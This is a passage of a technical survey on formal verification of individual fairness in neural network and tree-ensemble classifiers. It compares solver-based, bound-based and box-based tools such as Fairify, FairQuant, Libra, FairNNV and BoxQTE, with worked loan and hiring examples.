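When the solver runs out of time on a region, Fairify shrinks the network and tries again. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs to find neurons that never switch on. It deletes the ones whose values look clearly different from those of active neurons, with a cutoff at the 5th percentile, and then gives the solver another 100 seconds.

This heuristic pruning is not sound for the original network, because a neuron that stayed off 1,000 times may still switch on for some rare applicant, and deleting it could change that applicant's label. A certificate therefore holds only for the altered network. A counterexample might also exist only in the altered network, but running the original on the same two people is an easy way to check.

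Biswas and Rajan reply that the developer can deploy the altered network instead of the original. Each region has its own altered copy, so the software would have to look up an applicant's region and use the copy for it. This preserves fairness because counterparts share a region and are therefore evaluated by the same copy. Biswas and Rajan found that the pruning did not reduce accuracy, although data on real people provide little evidence about accuracy in regions that contain hardly anyone, like the one with the 89-year-olds.

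The reply helps a developer who is free to change the product, but not a regulator who wants to know whether last year's decisions were fair, because the original network made those decisions. However, Fairify used the second attempt on only 182 of the 3,020 regions and got an answer in 48, so at least 98% of all its answers rely only on sound pruning.

### Other solvers on the same networks

Part of Fairify's slowness is due to Z3. HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, tested 20 of the same networks with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which looks for the best solution to a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The method replaces each ReLU neuron with linear conditions and a switch b that is 0 or 1:

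weighted sum = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
if b = 1, then x = 0; if b = 0, then s = 0

The neuron's output x equals its sum when the switch b is 0. When b is 1, the sum is negative or zero and x is zero. The solver first lets each b take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound on the answer. It then sets the switches to 0 or 1, one after another, to tighten the bound.

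HyFair found more violations than Fairify on 17 of the 20 networks and found the first one sooner on 18. On AC1, a census network with 45 neurons, HyFair found an average of 23 violations per run, compared with Fairify's 1.4, and took half a second to find the first, compared with 82 seconds. Z3's counterexamples tended to lie close together, while the MILP solver's came from different parts of the domain. However, the two tools use different criteria for unfairness. HyFair counts a pair as unfair if the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by more than 0.05, even if the labels are the same.

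HyFair reports the bank networks BM4 and BM7 as certified fair, but its comparison lists violations that Fairify found in both. For BM7, the scores of people who differ only in age fall into about five separate bands, each 0.05 wide, so some must be at least 0.15 apart. That contradicts a certificate that no two of these scores differ by more than 0.05. The paper doesn't explain the conflict, which could come from a time limit, rounding or a narrower domain. Certificates are harder to check than counterexamples, because trusting one means trusting the program that produced it.

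Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, also found violations in BM4 and BM7. Their search starts from a person in the data, records which neurons are on, and uses a solver to look for a different value of the protected attribute that would change that pattern. Starting from up to 1,500 people per network, it found violations in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks. Fairify had left five of these undecided after 30 minutes, but the search sometimes took far longer, including ten hours on BM4. It found no violations in GC4, where Fairify had found counterexamples in just two of 201 regions.

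Together, the two tools' results show that at least 24 of the 25 networks are unfair somewhere. Only GC5, a German credit network with 138 neurons, has no known counterexample. Fairify therefore could not have certified most of these networks as a whole, even with unlimited time. Random testing would have missed some of the violations. When Huang and colleagues sampled people from the data and changed their ages at random, the predicted labels never changed in four of the bank networks, although all four have counterexamples.

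To test whether a solver can prove that a fair network is fair, Huang and colleagues set the weights on age to zero in five German credit networks, so age could not affect the decision. Their tool PyFair proved two of them fair within the 30-minute limit. The one with 24 neurons took 40 seconds, and the one with 23 neurons took 1,798. The three larger networks, with 64 to 138 neurons, timed out even though they were also fair, so a timeout is not evidence that a network is unfair. The zero weights are enough to prove all five fair immediately, because the two copies of the network that PyFair compares receive the same numbers, but the solver worked through the paths of the two copies one by one.

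Huang and colleagues count the absence of a counterexample as a proof only if the formula represents the decision rule exactly, the domain includes all the limits on valid inputs, and the solver has explored every path. Even then, as with Libra, the proof does not cover rounding.

### Splitting only where a counterexample turns up

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) doesn't fix the regions in advance, and it replaces the general-purpose solver with one made for neural networks. Biswas and Rajan had tried such solvers and found that they accepted only queries about one network with one input. *DeepGemini* meets this restriction by merging the two copies into a single network, as Athavale and colleagues later did. For a credit network that reads age and race, the merged network has three inputs: age, race and race′.

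Individual fairness then becomes a safety property, a requirement that every input in a given box produces an acceptable output. Here an output is acceptable if both copies choose the same class. Xie and colleagues prove that the original network is fair exactly when the merged one has this property, so the reduction loses nothing. DeepGemini passes the merged network to Marabou and proceeds as follows:

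1. Put the whole input domain in a queue.
2. Take the first region from the queue and call the verifier.
3. If the region is fair, add its share of the domain to the fairness score.
4. If not, or if the verifier can't tell, cut the region in half along an unprotected attribute and put both halves at the back of the queue.
5. Repeat until time runs out or the score reaches 100%.

The fairness score is the certified share, which can only rise during a run.

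For the lender, the first call covers everyone and finds a counterexample. Suppose DeepGemini then cuts education between 2 and 3. The half with degrees is fair, so the score is 40% after three calls. The other half contains violations, and cutting it at an income of 50 gives two halves that also contain violations. Cutting these at 25 and 75 gives two fair quarters and raises the score to 70% after nine calls. Four more calls raise it to 85%, still below the true 95.2%. The large fair region needs only one call, and most of the work goes to incomes near the violations. The drawback is that the first calls cover the largest regions, where the most neurons are unstable.

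DeepGemini needs a rule for choosing which attribute to cut. Xie and colleagues tried choosing the attribute with the most influence on the output, the one with the most influence on an important neuron, or a random one, and they also tried mixtures of these rules. No rule was best in every case, and they recommend trying random choice first.

The test networks had four hidden layers of 10, 20 or 30 neurons. Half were trained on data in which no decision depended on the protected attribute, and half on a biased version. The verifier checked networks trained on the German credit data for age bias among people who have a house, and networks trained on COMPAS for race bias among women under 25. It reached an answer for every network without timing out, although the largest COMPAS networks took about three and a half minutes each. It found counterexamples for 54 of the 60 networks trained on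 biased data and 17 of the 60 trained on fair data, which shows that removing bias from the data doesn't guarantee a fair network. It proved the other 43 networks trained on fair data fair for everyone in the group. Fairify's benchmark could not have produced this result because its networks are mostly unfair.

Xie and colleagues also compared DeepGemini with Libra on COMPAS networks with five hidden layers and 50 to 250 neurons. In half an hour per network, DeepGemini certified an average of 51% of the domain and Libra 27%. Libra spent most of its time on a preliminary analysis and often never reached the fairness check. It ran with its default settings, which may explain part of the gap.

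FaVeR, a more recent tool, also uses counterexamples. It combines a logic solver with convex optimization, and it repairs the network as well as verifying it (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, 2025).

### One bound for the whole domain

Benussi, Patane and colleagues, in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022), divide nothing. They calculate one number for the entire domain: the largest difference in output between any two similar people. A network f is ε-δ-fair if

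for all x, x′ in X: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Here f gives the probability of approval and d measures how different two people are. ε limits the total distance between them, whereas ε-fairness sets a separate tolerance for each attribute.

Suppose the lender turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid, and d treats two applicants as similar only if they match on everything except possibly sex. The worst pair has no schooling and an income of 54. The woman scores −6 and the matching man 6, which gives approval probabilities of 0.2% and 99.8%, so δ must be at least 0.995. δ measures how severe the worst case is, but it doesn't reflect that 95.2% of the pairs get equal treatment.

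A limit on the change in probability also avoids the chain argument against ε-fairness. Over N small steps from one person to another, the probability can change by up to N·δ, so the network can still approve some people and refuse others. But the limit no longer guarantees that similar people get the same label. Two similar people with probabilities of 49% and 51% satisfy it for δ = 0.02, yet only one of them gets the loan.

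The measure d can be simple, with a weight of zero on the protected attribute and equal weights on the rest. Benussi and colleagues also learn it from data. They first train a simple model to predict the protected attribute from the other attributes. The weights of that model show which combinations of attributes give away a person's race or sex, and d then ignores differences along those combinations:

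d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′))

where the matrix S removes the revealing directions. If postcode strongly predicts race, for example, two people who differ mainly in postcode count as nearly identical. This catches something that individual fairness misses. A network that never reads race is automatically fair to exact counterparts, but it can still treat people differently through postcode.

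To find the largest difference, Benussi and colleagues encode two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, much as HyFair later did. They encode ReLU neurons exactly but approximate the final sigmoid and, for the learned measure, the set of similar pairs. They bound the sigmoid above and below with piecewise-linear functions, which gives an error of around 0.00001 with 32 grid points. They replace the set of similar pairs with a box that surrounds it. With 36 independent directions, the corners of the box are √36 = 6 times as far out as ε, so the program also considers pairs that are much less similar than intended. Neither approximation can make the result, δ*, smaller than the true maximum. A low δ* therefore proves fairness, but a high one may be partly an artifact of the box.

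The solver finds an upper bound on δ* early and keeps lowering it. A run that stops early therefore still gives a valid but looser guarantee for everyone, whereas a timeout in Fairify gives no guarantee for the region being checked.

Benussi and colleagues tested networks that predict income, credit risk, payment defaults and crime rates. The networks had one to four layers, and each run was limited to three minutes. None of the networks had the protected attributes as inputs, but δ* still exceeded 0.5 for every network once ε reached 0.25. Benussi and colleagues conclude that people this similar could get different labels. Because δ* is an upper bound, a value above 0.5 means only that the method can't rule out a difference that large.

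An extended version of *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* adds networks with two layers of up to 2,048 neurons each, far larger than any in Fairify's benchmark. The solver still found a bound that rules out some differences within three minutes, but the bound was looser for the larger networks, most likely because the solver had less time relative to the size of the problem. On smaller networks, the bound improved mostly in the first 200 seconds.

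### Regions where some people are approved and others refused

An exact method compares each person with their own counterpart, so it can certify a region that contains both approvals and refusals. For example, the lender's 800 pairs with a degree have incomes from 1 to 100, and about half of them get the loan, yet one solver call proves that sex never affects the decision. According to Kim and colleagues, FairQuant, which works with bounds, certifies a region only if its bounds show the same label for everyone in it. To certify these pairs, it would need at least four boxes to separate the approved applicants from the refused.

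Four boxes are enough only because education has whole-number levels. With two continuous attributes and a decision boundary that runs diagonally across the domain, boxes never fit the boundary exactly. A 10 × 10 grid of equal boxes leaves the ten on the diagonal undecided, which is 10% of the domain. Reducing that to 1% takes 100 × 100 boxes. If the protected attribute has no effect, an exact solver could in principle certify the whole domain in a single call.

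That call can take far too long, as it did for the networks with zero weight on age. Kim and colleagues found that Fairify could certify only networks of up to about 100 neurons, while FairQuant often finished in seconds. FairQuant can check many more regions because each of its calls takes so little computation.

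## Proofs by bounding the network's outputs

FairQuant's calls take little computation because they don't search for a counterexample. Each call passes a whole region through the network, once for women and once for men, and calculates lower and upper bounds on every neuron's output. If the bounds on the final score place everyone in the region on the same side of the approval threshold, FairQuant certifies the region.

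### Intervals and symbolic bounds

The simplest version uses intervals. For each neuron's weighted sum, it calculates the same lower and upper limits that Fairify uses to find neurons that are always off. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero, and the results become the limits on the next layer's inputs.

The method is sound because each interval contains every value that its neuron can take, so the last interval contains every possible score. It can also cover rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) do in *ReluDiff*, a tool for comparing two versions of a network.

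Intervals are often far too wide because they don't preserve which input produced which value. Paulsen and colleagues give the example of 2.1x − 2x for x between −1 and 1. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic subtracts [−2, 2] from [−2.1, 2.1] and gets [−4.1, 4.1], as if x could be 1 in one term and −1 in the other.

Symbolic bounds avoid this by carrying formulas in the original inputs instead of numbers, so that 2.1x − 2x simplifies to 0.1x. Linear layers only add and scale such formulas, which causes no error. An unstable ReLU is not linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum z runs from a negative l to a positive u, FairQuant's lines are

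λ·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ λ·(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l)

The lines are parallel with a gap of −λ·l between them, so every unstable neuron adds some slack to the bounds, and later layers can magnify it. In a smaller region, l or u usually moves closer to zero and the gap narrows, disappearing once the neuron is stable.

### The hiring network in full

The toy hiring network of Kim and colleagues is small enough to compare the bounds with the truth. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, sex x₂ (0 for women, 1 for men) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It calculates

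h₁ = 2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 1.2·x₃

h₂ = −0.2·x₁ + 0.7·x₂ + 0.4·x₃

output = 0.2·max(0, h₁) − max(0, h₂)

and gives a positive answer if the output is above zero.

Over the whole domain h₁ is always positive, so the first neuron is always on. h₂ runs from −1 to 1.8 for women and from −0.3 to 2.5 for men, so the second neuron is unstable for both. The slope λ is 1.8/2.8 ≈ 0.643 for women and 2.5/2.8 ≈ 0.893 for men. Substituting the two lines for max(0, h₂) gives

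women: 0.529·x₁ − 0.017·x₃ − 0.643 ≤ output ≤ 0.529·x₁ − 0.017·x₃

men: 0.579·x₁ − 0.117·x₃ − 0.793 ≤ output ≤ 0.579·x₁ − 0.117·x₃ − 0.525

The women's outputs therefore lie between −0.2 and 2.64, and the men's between −0.8 and 2.37. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so the domain as a whole is undecided.

FairQuant now splits the range of interview scores between 3 and 4. For scores of 4 and 5, the same calculation bounds the network's output between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.00 and 2.36 for men. Both ranges are above zero, so everyone with these scores gets a positive answer, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Plain intervals would have failed here because they give men a lower limit of 0.2·8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2. That limit uses no experience for the first neuron and five years for the second, although no man can have both.

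The next cut separates the score of 3 from the lower ones. At this score the second neuron is always on for men, so their bounds are exact, from 0.4 to 1.2. The women's run from 1.0 to 1.62. That certifies six more pairs and brings the certified share to 60%. These are the real outputs for the 12 pairs that remain:

| Years | Score 1, woman | Score 1, man | Same label? | Score 2, woman | Score 2, man | Same label? |
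|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.44 | −0.16 | No | 1.04 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.32 | No | 0.88 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.48 | No | 0.72 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.64 | Yes | 0.56 | −0.04 | No |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.80 | Yes | 0.40 | −0.20 | No |

Half of them are fair, so the true share is 24 out of 30, or 80%. In every unfair pair the woman gets the positive answer and the man the negative one.

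If FairQuant kept cutting regions until each held a single pair, it would certify all 24 fair pairs, prove five pairs unfair and leave one undecided. The undecided pair has a score of 1 and no experience. The network's output for the man is exactly zero, which counts as a negative answer, but FairQuant counts an output as negative only if its upper limit is below zero. This stricter rule leaves the pair undecided but never produces a false certificate.

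### Where to cut, when to stop and how to count

A cut in the wrong place achieves nothing. Paulsen and colleagues show this with the function

max(0, 5·x₁) + max(0, 2·x₂) − max(0, x₂)

for x₁ from 1 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Interval analysis gives a range from 4 to 17. Cutting x₁ in half leaves that range unchanged, whereas cutting x₂ at zero narrows it to the true one, from 5 to 16.

FairQuant estimates how much each unprotected attribute can change the output. It works backward from the output weights, allowing each unstable neuron to be either on or off. In the hiring network, one extra point of interview score changes the output by between 0.4 and 0.6, and one more year of experience changes it by between −0.16 and 0.24. FairQuant averages these limits over the two sexes and multiplies the upper limit by the attribute's range. The result is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the score and 0.24 × 5 =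 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant splits the score's range.

The rule is based on the output rather than the gap between women and men. For the loan classifier, FairQuant would first cut income (1 × 99) rather than education (5 × 4), even though only a cut in education can stabilize the neuron that favors men. It would never cut occupation, which has no effect.

A region can result from at most 20 cuts, after which it holds about a millionth of the domain. From the fifteenth cut on, FairQuant first tests up to ten random people from an undecided region together with their counterparts. If any of these pairs is unfair, it stops analyzing the region and counts all of it as undecided. This saves time, but a single unfair pair can leave billions of people undecided. One of the German credit networks has more than 435 trillion possible applicants, so a region after 15 cuts holds about 13 billion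 of them on average.

FairQuant finishes by adding up the shares of the certified regions. The published algorithm treats attributes as continuous and measures a region by multiplying the widths of its ranges. It would cut the interview score at exactly 3, certify everything from 3 to 5 and report 50%. Kim and colleagues instead count pairs in their example and get 40%. The 50% figure is correct for continuous scores, and the 40% figure for whole-number scores.

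When a protected attribute has more than two values, FairQuant needs one pass per value, and every group must get the same label. An attribute such as age in years would need dozens of passes. Kim and colleagues reduce age to two groups in their tests.

### Regions that cross the decision boundary

Among the lender's applicants with a degree, the network approves some women and refuses others, so their true scores fall on both sides of the limit. Tighter bounds would not let FairQuant prove a region like this fair or unfair, so it has to keep splitting the region until the undecided pieces along the boundary are small enough to ignore.

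The work needed to shrink the undecided share of the domain depends mostly on the number of attributes. If a verifier scales d unprotected attributes to run from 0 to 1 and divides the domain into cells of side h, it gets h⁻ᵈ cells. The decision boundary is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so it passes through roughly h^−(d−1) of them. Each cell has volume hᵈ, so these undecided boundary cells fill a share of about h of the domain. Halving that share requires halving h, which multiplies the number of boundary cells by 2^(d−1).

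| Unprotected attributes (d) | Boundary cells when 10% is undecided | Boundary cells when 1% is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 12 | 100 billion | 10²² |

FairQuant's limit of 20 cuts allows about a million regions. If every region lay on the boundary, the undecided share would be about 3% with 5 attributes and 28% with 12.

These figures are rough. A boundary that runs diagonally through the domain crosses more cells than one parallel to a side. But if the output depends mainly on three of 12 attributes, FairQuant will mostly cut those three, and the effective d is closer to three. The cutting must also end when the attributes are whole numbers, because a region with a single pair needs no further cuts. That probably helps explain why FairQuant left nothing undecided on networks for the COMPAS data, which have only six inputs.

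A large undecided share is therefore weak evidence of unfairness. Two networks that ignore sex can have very different undecided shares because one has a longer decision boundary.

### Bounding the difference between the two runs

The separate passes for women and men do not use the fact that counterparts share every input except one. A verifier can use this fact by bounding the difference between the two runs directly, layer by layer.

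In the hiring network, switching from a woman to her male counterpart raises h₁ by 0.5 and h₂ by 0.7. The first neuron is always on, so it adds 0.2·0.5 = 0.1 to the output. The second may be on or off, but max(0, ·) can't enlarge a difference, so its value rises by between 0 and 0.7. The man's output minus the woman's is therefore between −0.6 and 0.1. This range is exact and holds for all 30 pairs without cutting the domain. Subtracting the two separate output ranges for the whole domain would give −3.44 to 2.57.

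A pair can therefore get different labels only if the woman's output is above −0.1 and at most 0.6. Seven of the 30 pairs meet that condition, including all six unfair ones.

The general rules are simple. For a linear layer the bias cancels, so the difference in a neuron's sum is

Δz = Σ wᵢ·Δxᵢ

where Δxᵢ is the difference in input i. If a neuron is on in both runs, its output differs by Δz, and if it is off in both, by zero. If its state is unknown and Δz lies between a negative a and a positive b, two lines again enclose the result:

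a·(b − Δz)/(b − a) ≤ difference in output ≤ b·(Δz − a)/(b − a)

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this relaxation as part of an earlier tool called RaVeN.

Bounds on the difference between counterparts' scores can certify a region that crosses the decision boundary, provided the difference is exactly zero. Among the lender's applicants with a degree, the only neuron is off in both runs, so counterparts have identical scores and one pass certifies all 800 pairs. If sex has even a small effect in a region, pairs close to the approval limit remain undecided. The width of this undecided band depends on the size of the effect, and no longer on the size of the cells.

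Paulsen and colleagues developed the idea to prove that a compressed network gives nearly the same outputs as the original. They also merged two identical copies of a network and tested whether existing tools could prove the outputs equal. DeepPoly, which relies on bounds alone, could not prove it however long it ran. ReluVal, whose interval analysis FairQuant uses, timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second. In a toy example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), a refinement of ReluDiff, bounding two networks separately put the difference between their outputs between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff narrowed this range to −3.11 to 2.56.

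Kim and colleagues set aside tools such as ReluDiff because these tools compare two networks rather than two people. But a comparison of two people who differ only in sex can be rewritten as a comparison of two networks. Fixing sex at 0 in one copy of a classifier and at 1 in the other produces two networks that take the same remaining attributes as input and differ only in their first-layer biases. Adding a constant input of 1 turns those biases into weights, and ReluDiff handles networks that differ in their weights.

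Newer verifiers compare two inputs to the same network. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, use the links between runs at every layer, where earlier work used them only at the inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, allow the inputs to differ by a tolerance, as in ε-fairness. Their tool, TwoSafe, describes the two people by a shared position and a small offset for each. For an attribute between 0 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, the two values are

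x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The shared a keeps the two runs linked, while b and c let the values differ by up to 0.1. TwoSafe handles networks with 500 ReLU neurons, far more than the solver-based method for the same kind of property.

TwoSafe also proves a weaker property, in which a conflict counts only if the network is confident about both decisions. Athavale and colleagues argue that a person can review the low-confidence decisions. In a fairness audit, though, a network could satisfy this property while approving a man with high confidence and refusing a similar woman with low confidence, and the conflict would go uncorrected unless someone actually reviewed her case.

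Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, splits a proof into cases by whether a neuron's sum is higher in the first run or the second, rather than by dividing the inputs or by whether the neuron is on or off. In their small example, splitting a neuron in the usual way bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting by which run has the higher sum raises the lower limit to −0.067. SABRE still relies on approximations, so it can fail to prove a true property.

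Researchers built these tools for robustness and for comparing networks. Nobody seems to have measured how much they would raise the certified share of a credit or census network.

### A robustness verifier on a doubled network

An easier route would be to give an existing verifier a doubled network, as DeepGemini does. *CertiFair* (2022) builds one by replacing each weight matrix W with

[ W 0 ; 0 W ]

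Because of the zeros, the copies are not connected to each other between the inputs and the final comparison. A tool that bounds each neuron separately therefore loses the information about what the two people have in common, which is why DeepPoly and ReluVal failed on identical networks.

Kim and colleagues ran α-β-CROWN, which they consider the strongest robustness verifier, on the doubled network. It found counterexamples within seconds, reported the networks as unfair and stopped. The verdicts were correct but did not show how much of the domain is fair. Running the verifier on a single copy of the network with sex left free is no better, because it then checks whether everyone in the region gets the same label.

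The failure was due to the question as much as to the verifier. DeepGemini's loop of splitting regions and rechecking them would produce a certified share with α-β-CROWN too, though Kim and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Libra's forward and backward passes

Urban and colleagues' Libra combines quick bounds with an exact method. A forward pass uses the bounds only to divide the domain into regions where few neurons are unstable. A backward pass then computes exactly which inputs in those regions get each label.

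Two limits control the effort. U is the largest number of unstable neurons that the backward pass will accept in a region, and L is the smallest width to which the forward pass may cut an attribute. For each region, the forward pass does one of four things:

- If the bounds allow only one label, the region is fair and needs no more work.
- If at most U neurons are unstable, the region goes to the backward pass.
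- If more are unstable and the region is still wider than L, the forward pass cuts it in half along an unprotected attribute.
- Otherwise Libra excludes the region, and the user can return to it later with a larger U or a smaller L.

In Libra's credit example, with age as the protected attribute, the requested amount runs from 0 to 1 and the network has four hidden neurons. Libra allows at most two unstable neurons per region (U = 2) and a minimum region width of 0.25 (L = 0.25). All four neurons are unstable over the whole domain, so Libra splits it at 0.5. The lower half has only one unstable neuron, so it passes. The upper half still has four, so Libra splits it at 0.75. The region from 0.5 to 0.75 has two unstable neurons and passes. The region above 0.75 has too many and is already at the minimum width, so Libra excludes it. That leaves 75% of the domain for the backward pass.

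Libra also saves work by grouping regions. The neurons that are always on between 0.5 and 0.75 are also always on below 0.5, so one backward pass covers both regions. Two neurons could be either on or off, so the pass covers four cases instead of the 16 for the whole network.

The backward pass starts from an outcome, such as refusal, and works toward the inputs. At each layer it replaces the neurons with their formulas, and it tries both states of a neuron only if the forward pass did not determine which one applies. The result is a collection of polyhedra, shapes with flat faces, that together contain exactly the applicants the network refuses. A second run does the same for approval.

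Libra then drops the protected attribute from both descriptions and looks for an overlap. Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a network that refuses people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. Without the ages, the refused requests cover all amounts above 10,000 and the approved requests cover every amount. They overlap above 10,000, where the answer depends on age. In the example with four neurons, the overlap runs from 0.54 to 0.75, which is the 21% of the domain where Libra finds bias.

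Libra can certify a region that contains both approvals and refusals because the polyhedra follow the decision boundary. It also handles a continuous protected attribute such as age without a separate pass for each value. However, it may have to check up to 2ᵁ cases per group of regions. For some COMPAS networks with 20 hidden neurons, Urban and colleagues set U as high as 19, which allows 524,288 cases.

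Libra's reported share of bias is less exact than its polyhedra because it measures a box around each biased region to avoid a slow volume calculation. A triangle fills at most half of such a box, so the figure can overstate the bias.

### FairNNV and its score

FairNNV, the fairness module of the NNV toolkit, describes sets of people with star sets. A star set consists of a center c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and linear conditions on how far to move along each direction:

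{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where P·α ≤ q }

To apply a linear layer, the tool transforms the set's center and directions and leaves its conditions unchanged. *NNV* (2020), which describes the first version of the toolkit, notes that this is easier than the same operation on polyhedra. At an unstable neuron, the exact method splits the set into one part where the neuron is on and one where it is off. A network with N neurons can therefore produce up to 2ᴺ sets. The approximate method keeps a single, slightly larger set.

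*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) applies star sets to the entire input set. The method finds all the pieces where the network accepts women and all the pieces where it accepts men, then intersects each piece in the first list with each piece in the second. Like Libra's polyhedra, the pieces follow the decision boundary, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

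FairNNV examines one person at a time. It takes someone from a dataset, flips the protected attribute, lets the other numerical attributes vary by up to ε, and checks whether everyone in the resulting set gets the label that the original person got. The comparison is with a known label, so only one set has to go through the network, and the task becomes an ordinary robustness check. The documentation by VeriVITAL defines the Verified Fairness score as

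VF = (number of people with a certificate) / (number of people checked)

A person without a certificate counts as zero whether the tool found a violation or merely failed to reach a proof.

When ε is zero and the protected attribute has two values, the score equals the result of a test on the same people. When ε is larger, the score has the same limitation as FairQuant, because a person close to the decision boundary fails even if the model ignores sex. The steep fall in the score that Tumlin and colleagues report on the census data as ε grows therefore combines the effects of sex and of being near the boundary. Running the check again without flipping sex would separate the two effects, but they don't report such a run.

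VeriVITAL's documentation also compares ordinary models with models trained to reduce bias. The latter did better on the usual group measures but generally had lower Verified Fairness scores. The documentation suggests that the training may correct behavior on the observed data but not on other inputs. Another possible explanation is that group fairness can improve while individual fairness gets worse.

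Tumlin and colleagues presented the current version, NNV3, in September 2026. In this version, FairNNV still handles only classifiers, checks one protected attribute at a time, and does not cover group fairness. NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode that works with any of its features. The output sets computed in this mode may leave out some real outputs, so a "fair" result from it is not a certificate.

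## Exact regions in tree ensembles

A decision tree sorts people by comparing one attribute at a time with a threshold ("is income below 300?") until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. A random forest averages the numbers from many trees. A boosted ensemble adds them up, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Because each comparison uses a single attribute, the model's decision boundary runs parallel to the sides of the input domain. Boxes can therefore fit the boundary exactly, and a verifier can divide the domain at the thresholds in the trees.

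### The boxes of a three-tree loan model

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three boosted trees. The model's inputs are income (0 to 1,000), age (0 to 100) and race (codes 0 to 4), which is the protected attribute.

- Tree 1 gives −0.02 for races 2 to 4. For races 0 and 1, it gives −0.17 if income is below 300 and 0.85 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 0.70 for races 0 to 2 and 1.62 for races 3 and 4 if income is below 600. At higher incomes it gives −0.19 to people under 50 and 1.75 to everyone else.
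- Tree 3 gives 0.72 to people under 50 and −1.30 to everyone else.

The model approves the loan if the sum is above zero.

The trees have three, four and two paths, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. Each combination defines a box that contains the people who meet all the conditions on its three paths. For instance, one path in tree 1 requires race 0 or 1 and an income of at least 300, one in tree 2 requires race 0 to 2 and an income below 600, and one in tree 3 requires an age below 50. Together they give the box

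300 ≤ income < 600, race 0 or 1, age < 50

Everyone in it gets 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.72 = 2.27, which a sigmoid turns into an approval probability of 0.91.

Half of the 24 combinations contradict themselves, for example by requiring an income both below 300 and above 600, so their boxes are empty. The other 12 boxes cover the whole domain without overlapping, because each person follows exactly one path in each tree. The six boxes for people under 50 all have positive sums. These are the six for people aged 50 and over:

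| Income | Race | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300 | 0–1 | −0.77 | Refuse |
| 300 to 600 | 0–1 | 0.25 | Approve |
| 600 and above | 0–1 | 1.30 | Approve |
| Below 600 | 2 | −0.62 | Refuse |
| Below 600 | 3–4 | 0.30 | Approve |
| 600 and above | 2–4 | 0.43 | Approve |

The decision depends on race for people aged 50 and over with an income below 600, who make up about 30% of the domain. Each of them has at least one counterpart who gets a different label. The other 70% of the domain get the loan whatever their race.

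### From a pair of boxes to a region of counterexamples

Comparing every box with every other is slow in a larger model. BoxQTE, the tool that Zhao and colleagues presented in December 2025, uses the solver Z3 to find only the pairs that contain a violation. It encodes the ensemble twice, for a person x and a person x′. For every path π in every tree j, the formula includes the rule

if x meets all the conditions on π, then vⱼ = value(π) and pⱼ = id(π)

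where vⱼ is the number at the leaf and pⱼ identifies the path. The remaining conditions make the pair a counterexample, as in Fairify's queries.

Each solution is a counterexample, and its path numbers identify the two boxes that contain x and x′. Everyone in a box gets the same label, so BoxQTE can extend the counterexample to the region of the first box that overlaps with the second in the unprotected attributes. Suppose the solver finds that the loan model refuses a 55-year-old of race 0 with an income of 200 and approves the counterpart of race 3. The two boxes overlap at every income below 300 and every age from 50 up, so everyone in the first box has a counterpart with a different label. BoxQTE then excludes this pair of boxes and calls the solver again, repeating until no solutions remain.

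For ε-fairness, BoxQTE widens the second box by the tolerances before computing the overlap. It also supports the confidence threshold κ, but κ works less well here than in a network whose confidence falls gradually toward the boundary. In the loan model, a 49-year-old of race 2 with a low income has an approval probability of 0.802, but the model refuses the same person at 50. With κ = 0.8 and a tolerance of five years, people just under 50 therefore still count as violations, although the difference in outcome comes from age.

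### Why an auditor needs bounds on both sides

BoxQTE keeps a running estimate of the fair share, the part of the domain where nobody has a counterpart with a different label. If it has finished checking boxes that fill a share c of the domain and found a share u to be unfair, then

c − u ≤ fair share ≤ 1 − u

The gap between the bounds is 1 − c, the share of the domain still unchecked. BoxQTE checks the largest boxes first so that the gap closes quickly. In the loan model, the four largest boxes fill 48% of the domain, and one of them, which fills 12%, is unfair. After those four are checked, the fair share must lie between 36% and 88%, and its true value is 70%.

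*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive to a protected attribute on at most 1% of the input space. Counterexamples give a lower bound on unfairness, which can justify rejecting the model, but approving it requires an upper bound. If 99.2% of the space is certified fair, for example, at most 0.8% is unfair and the regulator can approve the model. If only 95% is certified and there is no lower bound on unfairness, the regulator can neither approve the model nor reject it.

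### Results on five datasets

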